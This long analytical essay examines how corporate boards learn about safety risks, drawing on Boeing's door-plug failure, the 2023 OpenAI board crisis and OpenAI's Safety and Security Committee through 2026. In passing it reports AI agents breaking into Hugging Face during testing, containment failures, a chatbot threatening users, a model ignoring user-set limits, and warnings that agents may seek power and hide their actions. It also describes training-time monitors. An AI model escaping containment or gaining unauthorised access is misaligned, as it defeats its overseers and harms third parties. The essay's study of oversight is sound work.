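The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, traced the failure to two days at the Renton factory. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers opened the plug on 18 September 2023, which required taking out four bolts, so that others could repair rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. Nobody created that record, which would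 have led to a new inspection. The next day workers closed the plug without the bolts while none of the specialists responsible for this job was on duty, and no inspector checked it.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) includes a Boeing photograph of the closed plug with its bolts visibly missing. Cabin panels then covered the plug. It moved up fractions of an inch on each flight until it came free, and a routine pre-flight check would not have revealed the movement.

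This is a hard test for the safety committee, because its remit included manufacturing and it had existed for four years when the workers left out the bolts. But the underlying problem was older than the committee. The instruction for removing parts was long and unclear, and the NTSB found that Boeing had had documented trouble getting staff to follow it for at least ten years. Boeing had tried to correct this several times. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, had accepted the corrections, but they had not worked.

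Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said that problems on the factory floor had turned up in "numerous Boeing internal audits" and in reports from employees, as California Insider's *Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off* recounts. Boeing was supposed to combine these warnings through its safety management system, a standing process for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that fixes work. The system was voluntary, and according to the NTSB Boeing was still developing it when workers built the Alaska Airlines aircraft. The NTSB judged it inadequate in the two years before the accident and found that it had not identified the risk in advance.

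An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes found similar weaknesses. It reported to the FAA in February 2024, after conducting more than 250 interviews and reading thousands of pages of Boeing documents. The panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, partly because a manager in their own chain of command might investigate the report. The panel had begun work in early 2023, before the door plug failed, so hindsight about that accident is unlikely to have shaped the interviews.

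The committee most likely lacked information from the factory floor, or received it in a form that made it look minor. But outsiders cannot see the committee's papers, and the directors may have read the audit findings and accepted management's assurance that it had fixed the problem. Each missing removal record would have looked like a paperwork fault. After ten years of such faults without a serious accident, people could easily have come to see them as normal, as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings.

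The committee still deserves some blame if it never asked the right question, such as which problems management had reported as solved more than once. The removal instruction would probably have been among them, and a director could have found that odd without knowing anything about door plugs.

Boeing's inspectors used removal records to decide what to inspect, so they didn't know to check the unrecorded job that most needed it. More frequent reports to the board based on the same records would not have helped. Someone would have had to check the aircraft without relying on the paperwork, for example by opening up a few finished planes at random. An AI developer has the same problem if its reviewers read only the conversations flagged by an automated filter, because they never see what the filter misses.

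Setting up a safety committee at Boeing did not guarantee that the committee would learn what auditors and factory workers already knew. This doesn't prove that board safety committees are useless. There is no public count of the hazards Boeing's committee caught, and one accident can't show how many others the committee prevented.

### How far the duty reaches

The law gives directors much less reason to look for dangers that nobody has flagged. Strine explains that stockholders usually lose these cases because they must concede that the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors. In 2015, a judge dismissed a suit against General Motors' directors over defective ignition switches that had killed customers. The company had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the stockholders' complaint was that it should have had a better one. An earlier claim also failed,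 in a case where managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from a properly formed audit committee.

If an AI company's model caused a disaster by manipulating people, and manipulation was missing from the company's list of dangers, a stockholder would similarly have very little basis for suing the directors. They would have had a reporting system and, unless someone had warned them, no red flag to ignore.

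The duty may even push boards towards routine. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to oversee critical safety risks and adds that documenting the effort may matter even more in litigation. Reviewing the same list of dangers each quarter gives a committee excellent minutes, while discussing vague worries from junior staff might leave an awkward record. Even so, a routine would have been a great improvement at Blue Bell, where a standing agenda item on listeria would probably have brought the test results to the board a year before the recall.

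Legal scholars disagree about how far beyond the law this duty should extend. Strine, Kirby Smith and Reilly Steel argued in *Caremark and ESG, Perfect Together* (2021) that boards should oversee legal compliance and wider social harms together, since a company that aims well above the legal minimum is less likely to fall below it. Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law professor at UCLA, considers *Caremark* itself a mistake and opposes extending it. Elizabeth Pollman, in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019), sees the duty mainly as holding directors to the company's legal obligations.

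On Pollman's narrower view, the duty would have barely applied to AI safety while few laws covered it. That began to change in January 2026, when California started requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that ignores its own framework may now be breaking the law, and a board that never asked whether staff were following it would look rather like Blue Bell's. But this legal requirement extends only to the dangers that the framework covers.

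*Marchand* is also easier to apply to some AI companies than to others. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to their models, so a court could readily treat model safety as mission critical. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and its directors could argue that the safety of one model is less central to its business than ice cream safety was to Blue Bell's. But courts have not limited the idea to companies with a single product. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that they have applied it to a drug developer's compliance with federal rules and to an auto parts company's financial reporting.

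There is good reason to doubt that the duty will have much effect, even where it applies. A stockholder who sues over a failure of oversight does so on the company's behalf, for the company's losses, so there is little to recover if a model harms the public without costing its developer much. The stockholders of a private AI company are mostly investors and employees who profit from rapid growth, and they may not want to sue. OpenAI's controlling foundation has no stockholders, so enforcement falls largely to public officials, including two state attorneys general who have agreements with the company.

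The suits also come late. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes them as following a "corporate trauma", by which time the customers or passengers are already dead. At Meta, stockholders claimed that directors had failed to make the company obey a 2012 privacy order from a federal regulator. The failure became widely known in the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, but the case did not reach trial until July 2025. The two sides settled on the second day, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified.

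## OpenAI's board before November 2023

Unlike the suit against Meta's directors, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI produced plenty of testimony. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charity's mission to enrich themselves. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). But Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, so they questioned former directors and executives under oath about what the board had known and who had told it.

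### The directors and their sources

OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, and the board of the original nonprofit controlled it. The directors' duty was to the mission of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure. But the structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, according to a report on her deposition by the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

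Three directors left during 2023, leaving six. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The independent directors were McCauley, Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the independent directors needed a manager's vote to do it. The board had no safety committee. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

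OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", according to courtroom reporting by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice. Zilis has four children with Musk and was hardly a neutral witness, but she had also sent Altman a message of support after his dismissal.

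In 2024, two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, defended management for not telling the board about ChatGPT before its release. They wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That explanation is reasonable, but if managers tell the board only about new models, the board won't hear about a new chat interface for an existing one. ChatGPT's release changed the risks because a huge number of people started using it.

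### Three disputed safety reviews

Much of the testimony concerned the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) describes it as an internal safety group that reviewed new models before release; it was not a board of directors. In October 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, described it as a joint body of the two companies, which had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review.

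Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and that the group's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors could not judge a model themselves, but they could find out whether the group had looked at it.

Accounts of the trial tend to blur three separate incidents.

| Model | When | What Altman told colleagues | What they found |
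|---|---|---|---|
| Three variants of GPT-4, or features added to it | Around the end of 2022 | The safety group had approved all three | It had approved one |
| An early GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, in India | Late 2022 | Nothing, by the directors' account | Microsoft had released it before the group's review |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for a review | The head of the legal department gave a different account, and the review went ahead |

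In the first incident, according to McCauley, Altman said that the safety group had reviewed three variants of a model when it had reviewed only one. The journalist Keach Hagey described what appears to be the same incident in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025, but referred to three enhancements to GPT-4 rather than three variants. Toner, a director, caught management's false claim by asking for the paperwork, which covered only one of the enhancements.

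The directors learned about the Indian release by luck. According to Hagey, an employee told one of the independent directors about the breach in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the group had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft first denied this to the New York Times in 2024, then acknowledged that it had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 without prior review, but said the group had approved the tests later. Because Microsoft made the release, the complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the board about it, which assumes that he knew.

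Campbell did not think the model itself was a huge risk. She wanted OpenAI to set a precedent by following its procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful. But there were some signs of trouble. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called Sidney was rude and misbehaving, although it is unclear whether that chatbot was using GPT-4. When Microsoft launched its new Bing publicly in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users and told a reporter that it loved him. Review methods were rough, so an earlier review might or might not have caught this behavior.

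Another warning came from Nathan Labenz, an outside entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. He has said that the early version would help with almost anything and that he thought the testing was inadequate. He contacted a director, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. Labenz says that the director later reported hearing that he had been indiscreet, and that he lost his place in the testing programme. His account is unsworn, but if it is accurate, the director went back to OpenAI's managers to assess a complaint about their own testing.

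Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described the third incident in a video deposition. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the department, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model was reviewed. Asked in the deposition whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

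*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that the New Yorker identifies this model as GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever's testimony also points to it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but Murati's evidence contradicts that assumption. She accused Altman of giving a false reason for skipping a review, but the review then took place.

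### How the complaints reached the independent directors

The GPT-4 Turbo incident reached the directors through Sutskever. Toner testified that the events leading to Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that the independent directors then asked him for screenshots and that he wrote them a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

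Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever believed her account of the GPT-4 Turbo incident and did not check it with Kwon. At the time of his deposition he still did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He also repeated a story that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive either. The memo named people the directors might talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had followed this up.

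Two of OpenAI's most senior people had warned the board, but much of the memo relied on a single witness, Murati. If she had misunderstood something, Sutskever would have repeated the mistake with the added authority of a co-founder. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that a second-hand report should lead to further investigation.

Murati's own check was better because she asked two people who should have agreed about a single fact. The directors could have done the same by calling Kwon, though they would have risked alerting Altman before they had decided what to do.

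### The dismissal and its aftermath

On 17 November 2023, the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Taylor and Summers joined.

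Sutskever voted for the dismissal and then signed the employees' letter. He testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati, who had supplied the evidence, also wanted Altman back. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) thought the documents mostly made Murati's own story more confusing.

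The new directors oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the previous board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The summary concluded that the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised that board for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.

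OpenAI has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot see how WilmerHale dealt with the three safety reviews. Zilis complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion with the directors. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, who joined the board only in 2024 and testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety.

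On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict was based on the filing deadline, so it didn't settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

### A safety problem or a quarrel about trust

On one reading, the board detected a failure of candour that mattered for safety. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that the former directors testified they had acted on a pattern in Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". McCauley said they had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. All three disputed reviews concerned OpenAI's main safeguard at the time between building a model and releasing it. David Schizer, a former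 dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his answers relied on facts Molo had asked him to assume, but his general point about boards is sensible.

On the other reading, the directors found no dangerous product and mishandled a dispute about trust. They never named a model that OpenAI should have withheld. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis, wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. There was also a more personal quarrel over a paper Toner co-published in October 2023, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She later said in a podcast that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her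 off the board (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported asking her to leave.

The directors did not discover a product hazard, and WilmerHale's conclusion that they acted because they had lost trust in the CEO fits most of the testimony. But a loss of trust can be a safety matter when a board gets nearly all its safety information from the person it no longer trusts. The directors had good reason to investigate how information was reaching them. However, they had not checked enough to justify a sudden dismissal to employees who had seen none of the evidence, and they made this worse by refusing to give examples.

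Because they failed, the board also lost two of the directors most worried about oversight. Campbell testified that she was concerned their replacements lacked the same kind of safety experience.

### Checking what management says

A part-time director can check a chief executive's statements against documents, as Toner did with the three approvals, although she cannot tell whether GPT-4 is dangerous. Checking statements this way requires no technical knowledge and works even when nobody knows what the danger is. If directors find that management is unreliable about small things they can check, they should put less weight on its assurances about things they can't.

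Suppose that a careful management gets 2% of its statements about safety reviews wrong, and a careless one gets 20% wrong. A director picks ten statements at random and asks for the paperwork. The chance of finding at least two errors is

careful: 1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.02

careless: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.62

Two errors in ten would therefore be strong evidence that management was careless, and the director would not have to decide whether anyone had lied. She could ask for more checks or a second source of information long before she considered dismissing anyone.

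OpenAI's directors heard about the Indian release because something had gone wrong. People don't seek out a director to report that a review took place on schedule, so the incidents the directors knew about were not a random sample of Altman's conduct. A defender of Altman could fairly say that a few bad incidents over a frantic year prove little about how reliable he usually was. The directors suspected a pattern, but they had no count of the times when his statements were accurate.

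The directors could have asked each quarter for a dated list of every model the Deployment Safety Board had approved. This would have exposed the claim about the three variants even if nobody had been suspicious. It would not have exposed the Indian release, because a list of approvals leaves out a model that nobody submitted for review, just as Boeing's removal records left out the door plug. To find that release, the directors would also have needed a list of every model in use, including at Microsoft, and someone to compare the two lists.

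## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

The board that dismissed Altman had no safety committee, and the board that replaced it created one on 28 May 2024. Less than ten days earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how people might keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Morris (2024) observed in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that this criticism might bring scrutiny of Altman's seat on the committee.

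Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led the new Safety and Security Committee, and the other directors on it were Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts, including former cybersecurity officials.

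### Independence in September 2024

After a 90-day review, the committee recommended changes, including to its own membership. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members of the reformed committee: Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Together with the full board, they could now delay a release until managers had dealt with a safety concern. The committee had already reviewed the test results and launch criteria for a new model, o1.

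Altman's departure from the committee removed the most obvious conflict of interest. But the five employees left too, including some who had run the teams that did the testing. The directors would still meet representatives of the safety and security teams regularly and receive reports on models after release. However, they would rely on the company's leaders for their main briefing, which covered the safety evaluations for each major launch.

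OpenAI also gave the committee the job of approving a new framework with success criteria for launches. This lets the directors ask which dangers management's list leaves out, though they may find its gaps harder to see once they have approved it.

### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI's next reorganisation, proposed in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, pressed OpenAI to drop the idea. Under the plan they eventually accepted, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as stockholders, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

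The two officials agreed not to object in return for commitments. The table lists those that concern the committee, from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

| Subject | What the committee or its chair can do | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Oversee and review OpenAI's safety and security processes and practices in developing and deploying models | What OpenAI counts as "safety and security" |
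| Approve | Use "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area, under a contract with the nonprofit | The wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published |
| Require | Order measures to reduce a risk | Whether these can include stopping a training run or internal use |
| Halt | Stop the release of a model or AI system, even if it is within the applicable risk thresholds | Whether this covers withdrawing a model that customers already use |
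| Attend and read | The chair can observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and gets the directors' regular papers and any extra safety information they receive | Whether managers must report a danger that no paper mentions |
| Use staff and resources | The nonprofit can call on the company's employees, models and research without charge, and its board settles any dispute about what is reasonable | How much help the committee has asked for |

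The committee's power to halt a release matters most for risks that management has not listed in the *Preparedness Framework*, because the committee can stop a model that has passed every test in the framework. A director worried about how a chatbot affects lonely people would not have to show that it had crossed a threshold. Kolter also sees the committee's job broadly. He included people's mental health among its concerns, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons, in an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

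On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, even though the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Directors therefore can't legally justify a risky launch by citing those interests, but the rule doesn't prevent them from being optimistic about a product they want to succeed.

California's attorney general, who enforces the memorandum, also gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. He can meet members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior people from the company every quarter. The memorandum doesn't provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, so he may learn about safety mostly from management, as the directors do.

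Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the agreements set out a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to KPBS (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

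### What reaches the directors

By the time a major release comes before the committee, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, has made its recommendation and senior leadership has approved or rejected it. The directors would most need to hear about cases where leadership rejected the group's advice. They would also want the group's original wording, since a summary by the people who overruled it might make the disagreement sound minor.

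In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of the committee's history. It comes from OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, which dates the change after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. An advocacy group's page, *OpenAI Report Card*, dates it just before the break-in.

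The timing is odd in either case, because the team was gone six months after OpenAI filled the post of Head of Preparedness. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* describes the appointment, made in February 2026. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company.

The tests may have continued much as before, perhaps with the same people running them, and testers who sit with the engineers building a model may even notice more. But the directors lost an obvious person to call. If one group now tests for biological weapons and another for hacking, a danger outside both areas can easily end up with nobody responsible for it. OpenAI's head of safety systems had also announced his departure in July, so by September a director might no longer have known whom to ask.

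A director could find out whether this matters by asking managers who took over each of the team's duties, and in particular who now looks for dangers that are not on the list. If several managers name different people, or no one, the committee can tell without reading any test results that responsibility is unclear.

### Risks in training and internal use

Release briefings come late in a model's development. Suppose a model spends five months in training and one month in use inside the company, and the directors receive their briefing two weeks before launch, around week 24 of 26. If the model broke out of a test environment in week ten, the directors will hear about it only if a manager thinks it belongs in a briefing about whether customers can safely use the finished product. The engineers may have fixed the fault months earlier and stopped thinking about it.

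The committee's remit includes model development, so it covers those first 24 weeks. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a Critical threshold, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. That should bring the most capable models to the directors' attention early. For a model that reaches only High, the framework ties the safeguards to deployment. But a model below Critical can still do damage during training, and a model that nobody has assessed may already have passed the Critical threshold.

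The break-in at Hugging Face happened during pre-release testing. Two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, examined the committee's record in *Not For Private Gain* (2026) but could not establish whether managers had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents.

The groups also point to a legal weakness. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, but the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI files under California law, mostly concerns models it releases. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it files, so a failure in internal use might break OpenAI's own policy without exposing it to that fine. OpenAI does promise in the *Frontier Governance Framework* to keep using and developing the *Preparedness Framework*.

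Since August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring has provided better information about training. It covers all reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, when the model is above a certain capability and can use tools. It also covers tests of such models. The monitors check a model's actions and any available reasoning for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

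Staff shouldn't call part-time directors about each of these alerts as it happens. But the committee could ask for a monthly list of every alert and pause, including those that staff dismissed as false alarms, and pick a few for someone outside the research team to reopen. The committee would then see the weak signals that launch briefings tend to omit. It would still miss behaviour that engineers had not designed the monitors to recognise.

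A committee briefed mainly before releases is likely to miss risks that arise in training and internal use. Its members have the authority to ask for more information, so what they miss depends on what they routinely receive and whether they have time to look further.

### Two formal delays

For 20 months after the committee gained the power to delay releases, outsiders did not know whether it had ever used that power. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien in November 2025, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. On 12 May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

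This is the best available answer to Weissman's complaint that the nonprofit never imposed itself on the business. The informal requests may be the more encouraging part, because when a director asks for missing data, someone has to look for it and may find a problem the director wasn't asking about.

But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, when or for how long, or whether it had found something management had missed. If the directors held back a model because its biology tests were unfinished, the delay was sensible but revealed nothing new, since managers already knew about the tests. If instead a director asked how the model answered suicidal teenagers and nobody had checked, the committee would have found a gap in management's risk model. Either case would count as one formal request for a delay.

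The lack of resistance is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's managers may respect the committee even when a delay is expensive, or the requests may have been small, or managers may have expected the delay anyway.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything dangerous. For each delay, it could publish the model's name, how long the delay lasted, and whether management or the directors first raised the concern.

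The committee's role in approving GPT-6 Astra is also unclear. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused much of the training and testing until the work met stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, announced the release and described much stronger protections against harmful hacking. The directors may have had nearly four weeks to review the first model at this level if managers briefed them when the first warning came, but only two days if managers waited until the rating was confirmed.

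The committee had no published standard for judging Astra's safeguards. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI last updated the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and had planned to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before those safeguards had been added. OpenAI accepted that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and before release, but had to design them while the model was waiting. A committee reviewing that work had to decide how much protection was enough, with less guidance than it would have had for a less capable model.

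Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set in internal tests. It is not known whether the committee asked for this, approved it or heard about it afterwards. If the directors insisted on shelving the release over management's objections, this would be the strongest evidence yet that they can act on a danger. If managers ran the tests and withdrew the model themselves because of the results, the episode reflects better on OpenAI's testing than on its committee.

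### Part-time directors and missing staff

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee in 2025, provided it could hire staff and play a robust role. By September 2026, he had co-written a critical report for Not For Private Gain. The committee's members were all part-time, and Calvin and his co-authors found no public evidence that any of the nonprofit's staff helped them oversee the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give away money, and it still had no chief executive. The report rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to provide resources.

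A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much staff would help. Suppose each of five directors gives the committee 15 days a year, which would be generous for people with other jobs. If OpenAI has ten major releases a year, each director can spend a day and a half on each, with no time left to review training or internal use. Two full-time analysts working 220 days each would add 440 days, nearly six times the directors' combined 75. They could also read raw test results and talk to engineers, leaving the directors' time for decisions.

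The agreements entitle the nonprofit to borrow the company's employees for this. But a borrowed engineer would later return to a manager whose work she had been checking, so the committee would do better to hire some of its own staff.

The other main complaint is the overlap between the boards. When the report came out, all ten of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman could therefore end up reviewing, as safety committee members, a plan they had supported as company directors. Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to the report. One was D'Angelo, whose company Quora runs a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer.

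The overlap between the two boards has some advantages for detecting risks. A director on both routinely reads the company's papers and can question executives in person. On safety matters, she must also consider only the mission in both roles. But two boards with nearly the same members and the same papers will probably miss the same things.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report directly, though its directors had addressed some of these points in court. Kolter testified that the committee used its powers and met no resistance. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit employed anyone on AI safety research. He replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain treats this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's duty to oversee the business. That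 is a broad conclusion to draw from an answer to a question about research, but if Taylor believed the nonprofit had an active part in safety, he had a good opportunity to say so.

Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and considers it a major loss for the public, but it rated OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases because of Kolter's testimony.

### Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, after the critics had published, the nonprofit added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is a senior adviser at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will step aside from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting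 observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Christiano's arrival met one of the critics' demands about six weeks before the deadline. The agreements had given OpenAI a year to find another director who, like Kolter, sat only on the nonprofit's board. There are now two such directors out of 11. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum, which is fair if only seats are counted. But the committee needed technical knowledge at least as much as another independent vote, and Christiano can read an evaluation without a manager to explain it. He may also still know people at OpenAI who would tell him about a problem informally.

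In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

Much of what worries Christiano could happen before any release. He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, speeding up their own improvement. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he also warned that reinforcement learning could encourage AI agents to seek power and conceal what they are doing. As a committee member, he therefore has good reason to ask for information from training runs. He had no vote on GPT-6 Astra because he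 joined six days after its release, and adding one expert does not give the committee a staff.

### What OpenAI still has to publish

The October 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to report publicly at least once a year on progress towards its mission. OpenAI does not appear to have published a first report, although a year has passed since the restructuring. The agreement doesn't require the report to mention the Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI could comply by reporting only on medical research and charitable grants.

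Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain when the committee used its powers, how it learned of safety incidents, and what budget and staff it has. It also wants the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. A dated account of how the committee learned of each incident would be the most useful of these for judging whether it can detect risks. If the directors learned of a containment failure from the press, rather than from their own sources in the week it happened, they need new sources.

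OpenAI's outside assessors could become one such source. In November 2026, OpenAI announced protocols for them that cover discussions with employees and the handling of disputes. The assessors would be much more useful to the committee if they could take a dispute straight to Kolter.

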